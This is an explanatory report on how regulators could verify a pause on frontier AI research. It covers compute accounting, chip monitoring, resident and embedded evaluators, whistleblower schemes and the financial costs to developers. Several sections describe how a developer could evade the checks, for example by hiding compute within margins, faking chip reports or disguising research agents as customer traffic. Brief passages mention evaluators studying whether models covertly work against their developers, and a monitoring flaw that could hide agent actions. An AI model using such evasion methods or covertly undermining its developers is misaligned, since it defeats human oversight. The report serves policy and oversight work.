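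Inspectors check the declarations by re-running a random sample of the declared work. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so an inspector can start from one copy, repeat the declared training and see whether the result roughly matches the next copy. For inference, inspectors can repeat a sample of requests. If 5% of the declared segments were false, 59 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one false segment. If each segment took a ten-thousandth of the cluster's monthly computing, the 59 checks would use about 0.6% of a month's computing.

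Finally, inspectors subtract the verified work from the total. Re-running a sample can expose a false declaration, but only this step can reveal work that the developer did not declare.

### What the unexplained computing could hide

An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation performs about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, or 10²⁶ in 30 days. If inspectors verify 95% of those operations, about 5 × 10²⁴ remain unverified, which is as many as 5,000 of the cluster's chips perform in the same 30 days. The table shows what a developer could do with that many operations.

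| Possible use | Amount that 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would cover |
|---|---|
| Training run of 10²⁶ FLOP | One-twentieth of a run |
| Training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's | One, with some left over |
| Runs at the draft treaty's upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 |
| Experiments of 10²¹ FLOP | 5,000 |
| Text processed by agents using a 100-billion-parameter model | Up to 25 trillion tokens |

Accounting this accurate would rule out the largest training runs at the site, but it could miss a run several times over the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, or thousands of experiments large enough to produce a useful algorithmic advance.

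Better measurement would help with the medium-sized runs. If inspectors verified 99% of the computing, the unexplained part would fall to 10²⁴ operations. But to rule out even one experiment of 10²¹ operations, they would have to verify 99.999%. Baker and colleagues, who do not claim anything close to that, designed their methods to find projects that use thousands of chips for several months. They expect that smaller uses could go undetected within the margin of error.

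Inspectors would also need to keep a running total of unexplained computing. If 5% went unexplained every month, the total after a year would be 6 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to train a very large model. A developer could spread the training over the year without exceeding the monthly margin.

An unexplained 5% isn't proof of a violation, so the order would have to set out what happens next. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for clarification, then move to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown of the cluster.

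Verifying that chips are switched off would be much easier. An electricity meter on each server could show that a research cluster had used almost no power for a month, without anyone having to work out what its chips had been calculating. A government could therefore make a pause easier to check by ordering developers to switch off their research chips. This would waste expensive hardware, though, and the order could not cover the chips that serve customers, which could also run research agents.

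### Why honest records may not add up

A developer could declare all its work truthfully and still appear to have computing unaccounted for. One reason is that training often repeats calculations to save memory. The chips first calculate the model's prediction, then work backwards to find how to adjust each parameter. The backward step needs intermediate results from the first step, but storing all of them can take too much memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them again.

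Training normally takes six operations per parameter per token: two for the prediction and four for the backward step. Repeating the whole prediction raises the total to eight. A run that would normally need 6 × 10²⁴ operations would then perform 8 × 10²⁴, and an inspector who estimated operations from power use would find a quarter of them unexplained. But if inspectors accepted repetition as an explanation without checking, a dishonest developer could use the chips for something else and claim to have repeated calculations.

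Baker and colleagues suggest limiting how much repetition a developer may claim. Allowing none would simplify the accounting but make training considerably less efficient. Inference does not normally have this problem.

Inspectors could instead count the hours that chips were running and assume the declared work ran efficiently. This avoids counting repeated operations, but it depends on a good estimate of utilisation. The cluster in the example has 72 million chip-hours a month. If the developer achieved 40% utilisation and the inspectors assumed 50%, the declared work would explain only 80% of those hours, and an honest developer would have to account for the remaining 14.4 million.

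The opposite mistake, underestimating utilisation, is worse. If inspectors assumed 40% and the developer secretly reached 50%, it could finish its declared work in 80% of the time and perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ hidden operations in the rest, five times the unexplained amount in the original example. To verify 95% of the computing this way, inspectors would need to know the utilisation to within about two percentage points. They could narrow the range by comparing similar jobs on similar clusters, or by giving honest developers technical help to reach the expected efficiency.

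### Tools for checking the records

Inspectors could check a developer's declarations with several tools, but none is ready to support a pause on its own. The table summarises how Baker and colleagues assess them.

| Tool | How it works | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip reporting | The chip signs a record of the code, model and data it used | Some chips have the necessary security features, and a limited version of the records exists | Attackers may be able to break the features |
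| Network taps | Devices sample the data that passes between servers or chips | Taps between servers look feasible, but nobody has solved the analysis | The best positions for a tap require redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Devices measure power, temperature or electromagnetic signals | Simple meters exist, while precise monitoring needs more research | Power use gives only a rough idea of the work done |
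| Secure re-execution | Trusted chips repeat a sample of the declared work | Researchers have tested parts of the method | A developer might fake records, and the method cannot find work left out of them |

On-chip reporting gives the most complete view because the chip has direct access to the code and data. It relies on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program without seeing each other's data, would also help. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot of private safety evaluations with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

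Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could defeat the current versions of these features. By Intel's count, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in related Intel and AMD technologies in 2024. Software updates can fix some flaws, but others are permanent, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Part of this worry comes from the international setting, where a government, its chip designers and its AI companies might cheat together. An American regulator inspecting an American laboratory would have less reason to suspect Nvidia. Baker and colleagues point out that an inspector who trusts a chip's own performance counters can estimate the chip's work without outside sensors. But the laboratory still controls the machines. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) warn that an operator can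 fake the activity reports that Nvidia's chips normally provide, so even a national regulator would want some measurements from outside the chip.

A network tap on a connection that carries 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so taps would have to sample the traffic. They would also need the keys to any encrypted traffic. A standard H100 server holds eight chips, enough for the experiments behind about half of the advances that Barnett studied. A tap outside the server would record a job arriving and its results leaving, but it would miss the data passing between the chips. Capturing that data would require manufacturers to modify some of the fastest and most proprietary parts of the hardware.

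Scher and Thiergart propose limiting a cluster's network speed instead of monitoring its traffic. Inspectors could divide the cluster into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast internal connections but very slow connections to the outside. Each group could send text to customers but could not exchange data quickly enough to join a large training run. The inspectors would not need to see any code. This could work well for a freeze on large training runs but would do little against small experiments, because each group could run 16 eight-chip experiments at a time.

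Re-execution has to allow for small differences that can arise even when the developer is honest, because chips round numbers and add them in varying orders. For inference, Baker and colleagues list six sources of variation, including hardware errors, and suggest a fix for each. For training, they worry more about a developer that fabricates its records. One defence is to make the developer use its training data in a random order that inspectors can verify, which makes a false history much harder to construct. This defence does not work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its training data as it goes and nobody can set the order in advance. Inspectors would need another way to check reinforcement learning, which is some of the work that matters most to a pause.

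Installing the equipment would also take time. Measuring every chip in the example cluster would require 100,000 sensors. Measuring every server instead would require 12,500, which would be cheaper but less precise.

### Tests of power monitoring

Researchers were using power measurements to identify jobs on supercomputers by 2020, and several studies in 2026 applied the idea to checking how AI chips are used. Gargiulo and Kulp placed a coil around a GPU's power cable and measured the current ten million times a second. They recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 open-weight language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their system distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, including on models that were new to it. Training was easiest to recognise when the chip updated the model's parameters.

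Those results are encouraging, but the operator was not trying to hide anything. Gargiulo and Kulp tested deliberate disguise separately, with 680 more samples. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) addresses a problem closer to the one a real inspector would face. Its measurements, taken on an Nvidia H200 with sensing equipment from the company Amodo Design, include episodes of training hidden inside work presented as serving customers. Other researchers can use the published data to test their own detectors.

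Monitoring a whole building's power use would require far less equipment than monitoring each chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a detector for the regular rhythm in power use that training creates as thousands of chips repeat the same steps. The researchers tested it on simulated measurements because they lacked real ones from data centres. Their simulation treats smaller training runs as background to the building's main workload. Such a detector might show that a data centre supposedly serving customers was mostly training a model, but inspectors enforcing a research pause would need to find the small runs.

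### Why research agents look like customers

Even a perfect detector of training would miss much of AI-driven research, because research agents run on inference. An agent designing a better training method and a customer's agent repairing payment software both read text, write code and wait for results. They may use the same model on the same chip within seconds of each other. They differ in the content of the work and who asked for it, which a power sensor cannot measure.

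Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference, because it uses inference to generate the model's attempts at a task. A sensor might detect the parameter updates between attempts, but the developer could run the attempts and the updates on different chips.

Scher suggests that automated classifiers could combine power measurements with other information, such as a job's memory use and the organisation running it. Cloud companies already offer something similar to detect unauthorised cryptocurrency mining. But mining repeats one distinctive calculation, whereas AI research involves many kinds of work. Scher expects most realistic definitions of forbidden research to be hard to enforce by classifying chip activity.

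Business records could help check a developer's account of how it used its chips. If a developer declared that a group of chips processed ten trillion tokens for paying customers in a month, but its invoices covered only nine trillion, it would have to explain the other trillion. Baker and colleagues include financial audits among their weaker, supplementary checks. Audits would work less well for free services, and a developer could arrange for a friendly company to buy the research as an ordinary customer. Serving customers from a separate cluster that can't send jobs to the research cluster would at least stop agents there from launching experiments on the developer's own chips.

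### Reviewing code and conversations

Reliably distinguishing research from customer service requires examining the content. Scher would run all inference, including the developer's own, through the kind of filter that could screen customers' requests. Inference needs relatively few chips, so a cluster that inspectors missed could run many agents. The filters would therefore have to cover almost every relevant cluster.

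Restricting chips to approved models would avoid the need to read conversations, but the chips would have to prove which model they were running without exposing the developer's secrets. The closest precedent is the technology meant to stop people from copying films and software. Scher notes that it has a poor record, even against users with much less money and expertise than an AI company.

Reviewing the code of training runs may be more practical. Scher argues that a developer doing secret research on a small hidden cluster would eventually want to use the results on a large one. If inspectors reviewed all training on large clusters, they could look for methods not known before the pause. They would not have to catch the original experiment, and they would have far fewer jobs to examine. For example, a regulator could ask each developer to deposit its training code on the day the pause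 begins, then compare the code of later runs with it. A developer could still save its discoveries until the pause ended, or use them at a site inspectors had not found.

New data can improve a model as much as new code, so inspectors would also have to review training data and perhaps limit how much of it is AI-generated. Scher thinks the methods for proving which data a developer used need more research.

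These checks would expose a lot of private information. Customers give AI models medical records, legal documents and unpublished software, and some pay for services that promise not to store their data. But to re-run a sample of requests, someone has to store them. Baker and colleagues suggest storing the data for only a few days, keeping a random sample or letting large customers hold their own records. They would also exempt customers with small amounts of data, but research agents spread over many small accounts could then escape the check. Storing the text adds only around 0.01% to the cost of processing it, so cost is not a serious obstacle.

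Developers would worry about their own secrets as well. A device that reads traffic inside a cluster could be very useful for espionage, so Baker and colleagues want both sides to examine its design and limit what information can leave the building. They also suggest using AI systems as auditors. An AI auditor could follow up on suspicious findings, and its memory, unlike a human inspector's, could then be erased. But anyone relying on it would need to be sure that nobody had tampered with it, and Baker and colleagues do not know when such systems will be reliable enough.

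### Tracking and locking chips

The technology for locating chips is more developed than the technology for checking how they are used. A chip can help to prove its location by replying to servers at known places. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within five milliseconds of a server's request can be no more than 500 kilometres from that server. That is accurate enough to catch some smuggling but not to identify a building. The chip signs each reply with a secret key stored inside it, and Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

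The chip industry has reportedly said different things in public and in private about whether this is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other companies, called the tracking rules in the proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

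The bill was close to becoming law at the end of the year. By November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December that the last senator whose approval was needed had agreed to keep it in the final version. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

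The Chip Security Act would do little for a pause on American research, because it covers chips sent abroad. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The mechanism could be location software or "periodic on-site audits", but Rehman objects that a company expecting an audit could move its chips beforehand. Even reliable location tracking would not show what a chip was calculating.

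Some researchers want the chips themselves to enforce the rules. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button" that includes chips with a built-in limit on operations and chips that stop working unless a regulator renews their licence. They acknowledge that some of this hardware is not ready to use. Scher and Thiergart were more optimistic about adding a secure processor to existing chips, estimating in late 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years. In 2026 Scher still counted verifying chip use among the measures that need significant research before anyone can rely on them.

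A working lock would let a government stop a whole cluster, but it would be less useful for stopping research while customer services continued. A chip allowed enough operations to serve customers all month could use them for experiments instead, so the regulator would still need to know which the developer was running.

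## What could inspectors and whistleblowers detect?

Inspectors with full access to a declared laboratory could probably discover most large breaches of a pause, because research leaves plans, messages and experiment logs that chip records do not contain. They would have little chance of finding an undeclared site unless someone who knew about it told them. Both breaches and undeclared sites get harder to detect as AI agents replace the people who might have reported them.

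The researchers who propose an experiment know whether it is meant to repair a faulty model or to test a design for its successor, and they have probably told colleagues. Insiders can also reveal work planned for next month, a side project on borrowed chips or a building the company never declared.

### An inspector's job

An inspector at a frontier developer would need to read the code, the experiment logs and the schedule that assigns chips to jobs. They would also have to attend research meetings and talk to staff without a manager in the room.

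| Source | Possible sign of a breach | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment logs | Runs that match no registered plan | A mislabelled job |
| Code | A new training method added during the pause | An approved safety project |
| Compute schedule | Researchers' jobs on chips declared for customers | Testing a fault in the service |
| Meetings and messages | Discussion of how new results will improve the next model | Planning for after the pause |
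| Purchases and contracts | Rented chips missing from the declaration | An ordinary product run by a subsidiary |

The inspector would look for several consistent signs, because one alone proves little. There would be strong evidence of a violation if the schedule assigned 200 chips to customers but the logs showed researchers launching jobs on them, and the notes of a meeting two days later recorded a discussion of using the results in a successor model. The meeting notes alone would not be strong evidence unless the order also banned planning for the next model, a ban that would be very hard to enforce.

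An inspector could not read every experiment log, but random sampling helps. If a laboratory runs 1,000 experiments a day and ten are forbidden, an inspector who reads the logs of 20 random experiments each day has about an 18% chance of picking at least one forbidden experiment on a given day, and a 98% chance over 20 working days. If only one experiment a day is forbidden, the chance over 20 days falls to about a third. These figures assume that the logs are complete and that the inspector recognises forbidden research when reading about it.

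Scher catalogues 28 ways to verify research restrictions and ranks the options for declared organisations by an informal judgement of their costs and benefits. AI-assisted code review comes first and full-time human auditors second, followed by monitoring software on employees' work devices. Cheaper measures rank lower. One is a regular statement, signed by at least five employees from different divisions, that no forbidden research is under way, though Scher thinks this would be ineffective against a highly competent adversary. Another is requiring developers to keep records and produce them on request, which would be easier to introduce than full-time auditors but would provide weaker evidence.

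### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants and banks

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, traditionally at least two per site. Under its rules, plants must give inspectors the same immediate access as regular employees and may not warn staff that an inspector has arrived.

To prevent capture, in which inspectors come to favour the company they inspect, the commission pays them itself, restricts their investments in the industry and normally reassigns them within seven years. A plant's operator can ask the commission to keep proprietary documents from the public but must still show them to the inspectors. A federal employee who leaks a trade secret commits a crime.

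Inspectors on site can still miss a serious problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. The damage had developed over years while resident inspectors were at the plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspector general later concluded that officials had let the plant delay a shutdown largely to limit its owner's costs.

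Large American banks also have government examiners working on their premises. About 65 from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency were at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when one trading unit lost more than $6 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank had omitted important information about the unit from its routine reports. Inspectors at an AI developer could also miss important information if they relied on summaries that the company wrote.

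Regulatory capture has been a problem in banking too. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found its supervisors too deferential to the banks. Federal law makes lead examiners wait a year after leaving the government before they can work for a bank they examined. A similar rule would matter at least as much in AI, where developers want to hire the same people a regulator needs.

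Banks get strong protection for their secrets in return for this access. Examination findings are confidential by law, and since 2006 a bank has been able to give its supervisors legally privileged documents without losing the privilege in other disputes. Without a similar provision, an AI developer's lawyers would have good reason to withhold such documents from inspectors.

### Challenge inspections

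Resident inspectors see only the sites they work at. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state. The accused state cannot refuse, although the treaty organisation's executive council can block the request by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. No state has requested such an inspection since the convention took effect in 1997.

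The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country. It can then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site, so five days may pass between the warning and the inspection. To protect trade secrets, it can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. Inspectors at a chemical plant might still find traces of a banned substance, but at a data centre they would need to examine the computers themselves. A pause would therefore need different rules, such as letting inspectors copy the logs immediately and seal the copies until both sides agreed on how to search them.

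The treaty organisation sends its own inspectors, most of whom can serve for no more than about seven years, to limit the risk of capture. The state that requested the inspection may send an observer.

States have probably avoided challenge inspections because requesting one is a public accusation, and the accuser would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing. A national regulator could avoid this problem by inspecting a few sites at random every month, so that a visit did not imply suspicion. In the United States, the regulator would usually need a warrant to enter a business without consent, but the standard for getting one is lower for a routine inspection than for a criminal search. A licence to operate a large cluster could also require the owner to admit inspectors.

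### The embedded evaluators of 2026

AI developers began testing a voluntary version of the resident inspector in 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the nonprofit METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In September, Amodei went further and promised a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic, partly to check whether the company kept its safety commitments and to report incidents. He called this the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

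The table shows how the main arrangements have differed.

| Arrangement | Evaluators | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pilot, July to August | One researcher each from METR and Redwood Research | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort | Broad summary only |
| Anthropic study, August to October | METR | Internal data and staff interviews | Two reports, with redactions |
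| Anthropic embedding, from October | Six METR staff | Tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | No veto, narrow redactions |
| OpenAI assessments, from November | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | Selected models, data and staff, depending on the project | Varies by evaluator |

OpenAI kept tight control of the summer pilot. CNA reported that the two researchers used devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

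Anthropic's October terms are better. Anthropic gave the six METR employees company computers and office space, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that Anthropic staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thought the redactions were justified.

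The exception for architecture would be a serious problem under a pause, because inspectors who could not see a network's design might not be able to tell whether a permitted run was testing a new one.

METR's two reports on Anthropic, published on 5 November, came from the earlier study. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that study was separate from the embedding programme, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table describing the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Readers can see roughly where the gaps are, but they still can't check the evidence.

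The other report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows why an outside judgement is useful even when the company has been open with its evaluators. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Under a mandatory pause, whether a developer could restart its research could depend on a similar disagreement.

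### Why critics say the access falls short

OpenAI signed agreements with its four assessors on 16 November. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reproduces the terms, which are much narrower than Altman's promise. Apollo's team of six has four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey. Transluce has six weeks to examine alignment tests and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

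thezvi objects that the evaluators have no access to the company's Slack messages and can speak only to certain people. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI is following its own safety commitments, which was part of the job that Amodei had described. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, wrote that he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised access like an employee's.

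OpenAI has defended its approach as a balance between deep access and confidentiality. Companies also worry that evaluators might take secrets to a rival, a risk evaluators can reduce but not eliminate. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which keeps information from most of METR's own staff.

Apollo's terms bar it from publishing anything it learned from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it would be too restrictive for enforcing a pause, because an employee's account may be the only early evidence of a breach. A government inspector could pass that account to the regulator in confidence, and the regulator could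 act on it even if it were redacted from the public report.

Evaluators can also be captured through money. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR takes no payment, but developers give it model access that it also uses for its own research and engineering, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. A regulator could pay evaluators from a levy on all developers, so that no company could choose its evaluator or cut off the evaluator's funding.

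### Protection for whistleblowers

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. It also forbids frontier developers to retaliate against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, but it protects only the few employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A technician who noticed an undeclared cluster would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report violations of state or federal law to the authorities. A legally binding pause would make that general law much more useful, since secret research would then be a violation that any employee could report.

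The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects a wider group, including contractors, former employees and suppliers' staff, and makes an employer prove that a dismissal was not retaliation. Since August 2026 it has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. But the Act exempts most research, so secret experiments might not breach it.

A US federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect employees and contractors who report AI security flaws or violations of federal law, and would prevent companies from using contracts to waive those protections. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and Congress had not passed it by mid-October 2026.

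That provision matters because confidentiality agreements can discourage people from reporting even when courts would not enforce them. Until May 2024, employees leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. A 2016 federal law already lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime or other violation, but someone who doesn't know about the law may still believe their agreement forbids it.

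These protections mostly cover reports to officials or managers, but an employee may find it easier to talk to an evaluator who works in the same office. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its sensitive-information policy. Two of them, Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said former colleagues had become afraid to speak. A pause law could prevent similar disputes by stating that employees may lawfully report to embedded evaluators.

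### Rewards

Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects because of their information. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. If a developer with $65 billion in revenue were fined 3% of that revenue, the reward would be between $195 million and $585 million. That is probably more than enough to make up for a lost career and worthless company shares.

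Basing a whistleblower's reward on a percentage of the fine has two drawbacks under a pause. If the regulator ordered a developer to delete an illegal model but collected no fine, the whistleblower would get nothing. If the fine grew by $20 million a day, a 10% reward would grow by $2 million a day, so an employee could profit by waiting another month to report. The law could set a minimum reward and reduce rewards for unreasonable delay, as the securities regulator already can.

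### Fewer human witnesses

A large secret project is hard to hide partly because so many people know about it. If *n* people know and each has an independent chance *p* of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 300 people know about prohibited research and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 95%. If AI agents do most of the work and only ten people know, that chance falls to about 10%, and it could be even lower because the company could choose ten people it trusted. Each of the ten would need a 26% chance of reporting to bring the overall chance back to 95%.

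Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI, which is few enough for a government to pay attention to them. AI agents are much easier to copy and harder to count, but monitoring them closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

Records of AI research agents' activity could partly replace human testimony. A regulator could require developers to record every research agent's instructions, messages and tool use, and to store a copy where the company could not alter it. METR already proposes to investigate incidents by reading transcripts as well as interviewing staff. But records from a declared computing cluster would not cover agents running elsewhere. Monitoring can also miss activity, and a flaw that evaluators found in OpenAI's monitoring during the summer could have hidden hundreds of actions.

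Developers might also train agents to refuse forbidden research or report it. Scher and Thiergart think that making current models reliably refuse to violate international agreements would probably take a few years of work, and that doing the same for future models may be extremely difficult. A company that wanted to cheat could also train this behavior out of its own copy. Electricians, accountants and chip suppliers are harder to replace with agents than researchers are, so a whistleblower scheme should cover them too.

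### Secret data centres

Scher thinks data centres unknown to the authorities are the hardest problem in verifying research restrictions. These centres could run both the experiments and the AI agents that design them. A secret project has needed skilled researchers as well as chips, but if agents become good enough, it will need only the chips.

Small sites may be impossible to find. Scher knows of no method that could reliably locate every cluster of eight H100s, and eight are enough for about half of the advances that Barnett studied. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, which would not stand out in an ordinary office building. A site with 1,000 H100s uses roughly as much electricity as 1,000 American homes, and its chips alone would cost about $30 million. It would also leave more financial records and involve more suppliers, so the authorities would be much more likely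 to notice it.

Scher ranks whistleblowers first for detecting covert projects, then intelligence gathering on organisations already known to be high-risk, then searches for unknown ones. Agencies could look for unusual hiring or chip rentals and monitor public research, since some people might publish forbidden results for ideological reasons. Interviews with researchers come next, ahead of search warrants and inspections. Scher places lie detectors and sting operations near the bottom. American intelligence agencies use polygraphs on their staff, but scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. He thinks a weak result could still prompt further investigation.

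He also warns that governments could misuse these powers to suppress political opponents or legitimate research. Whistleblower channels carry relatively little of that risk because they don't require the government to watch everyone who might break the rules. Intelligence gathering carries more, and US law would limit it more tightly when the targets were Americans. At home, a regulator with a credible tip could instead use subpoenas and search warrants, but it would have no such powers over a site abroad without the host government's help.

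## What would a pause cost developers and their lenders?

A 90-day pause would probably cost a leading developer a few billion dollars at most, which the largest companies could afford. Developers would keep earning money from existing models, and they could use some of the chips freed from research to serve customers. A pause that held revenue down for years would be much more dangerous, because developers have promised to pay for computing capacity into the 2040s and are relying on rapid growth to meet those commitments.

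### What the losses would consist of

**Idle capacity** is the easiest loss to calculate. Chips lose value whether or not anyone uses them, so the loss grows in proportion to the length of the pause.

Developers would have fixed obligations with or without a pause, but a pause could reduce the income meant to pay for them. These obligations also grow as suppliers deliver more capacity.

A pause would delay revenue from a developer's next model. Doubling the length of the pause can more than double this loss, because revenue from each new model helps pay for the one after it.

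How a pause affects a developer's **standing against its rivals** depends mainly on who else has to stop. If an order covered every American developer, their ranking would stay roughly the same, but a company ordered to stop alone could lose customers within weeks.

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. That figure may overstate how much revenue depends on new releases, because customers tend to move to each new model when it comes out. If no developer could release a better one, many customers would presumably keep paying for the one they had. Prices might also fall more slowly. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September, after OpenAI's fivefold cut in July.

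A pause on AI-driven research would also interfere more directly with Anthropic's plans. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the company's share prospectus to mean that recursive self-improvement is its core business plan and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it.

### What developers have promised to pay

Anthropic's prospectus is the best source on a developer's obligations. The 10 November 2026 version discloses $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the year to 30 September 2027. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $451.6 billion is due before the end of 2030. The total excludes another $150–175 billion in possible payments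 because those deals have no fixed dollar commitment, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026).

About $213.8 billion of the total is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and regulatory approval, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026), which covered a slightly earlier version. The table shows the exit terms of the largest named deals, mostly from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

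| Supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion in rent | No, except on default |
| Google | At least $121 billion | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $45 billion | Only for a serious breach or undelivered capacity |
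| Nscale | Up to $45 billion | Only in limited cases, but it pays only for delivered capacity |
| Lambda | About $41 billion | Partly, if Lambda fails to secure a site in time |

Anthropic owes the minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft even if it leaves the chips idle, but its customers have committed to far less. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, and that many contracts let customers reduce their use or leave with little or no notice.

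Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) on 19 November also raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). About $79.4 billion of that went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

OpenAI plans to wait until 2027 to list its shares, and the public figures for its obligations are older and less certain. In November 2025, Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion in computing spending by 2030. The Information reported in September 2025 that the company expected to burn through $115 billion by the end of 2029, but OpenAI's revenue has grown a lot since then, so that projection is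 probably out of date.

The large technology companies spend even more. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported after the companies' first-quarter results. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI capital spending, including data centres and power, will total about $7.6 trillion from 2026 to 2031, according to R&D World.

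### Who holds the risk

A company can buy chips with its own cash, borrow to buy them, or rent them from someone else. The choice determines who loses money if the chips earn less than expected.

| Source of money | How it works | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | The company buys chips outright | Its shareholders |
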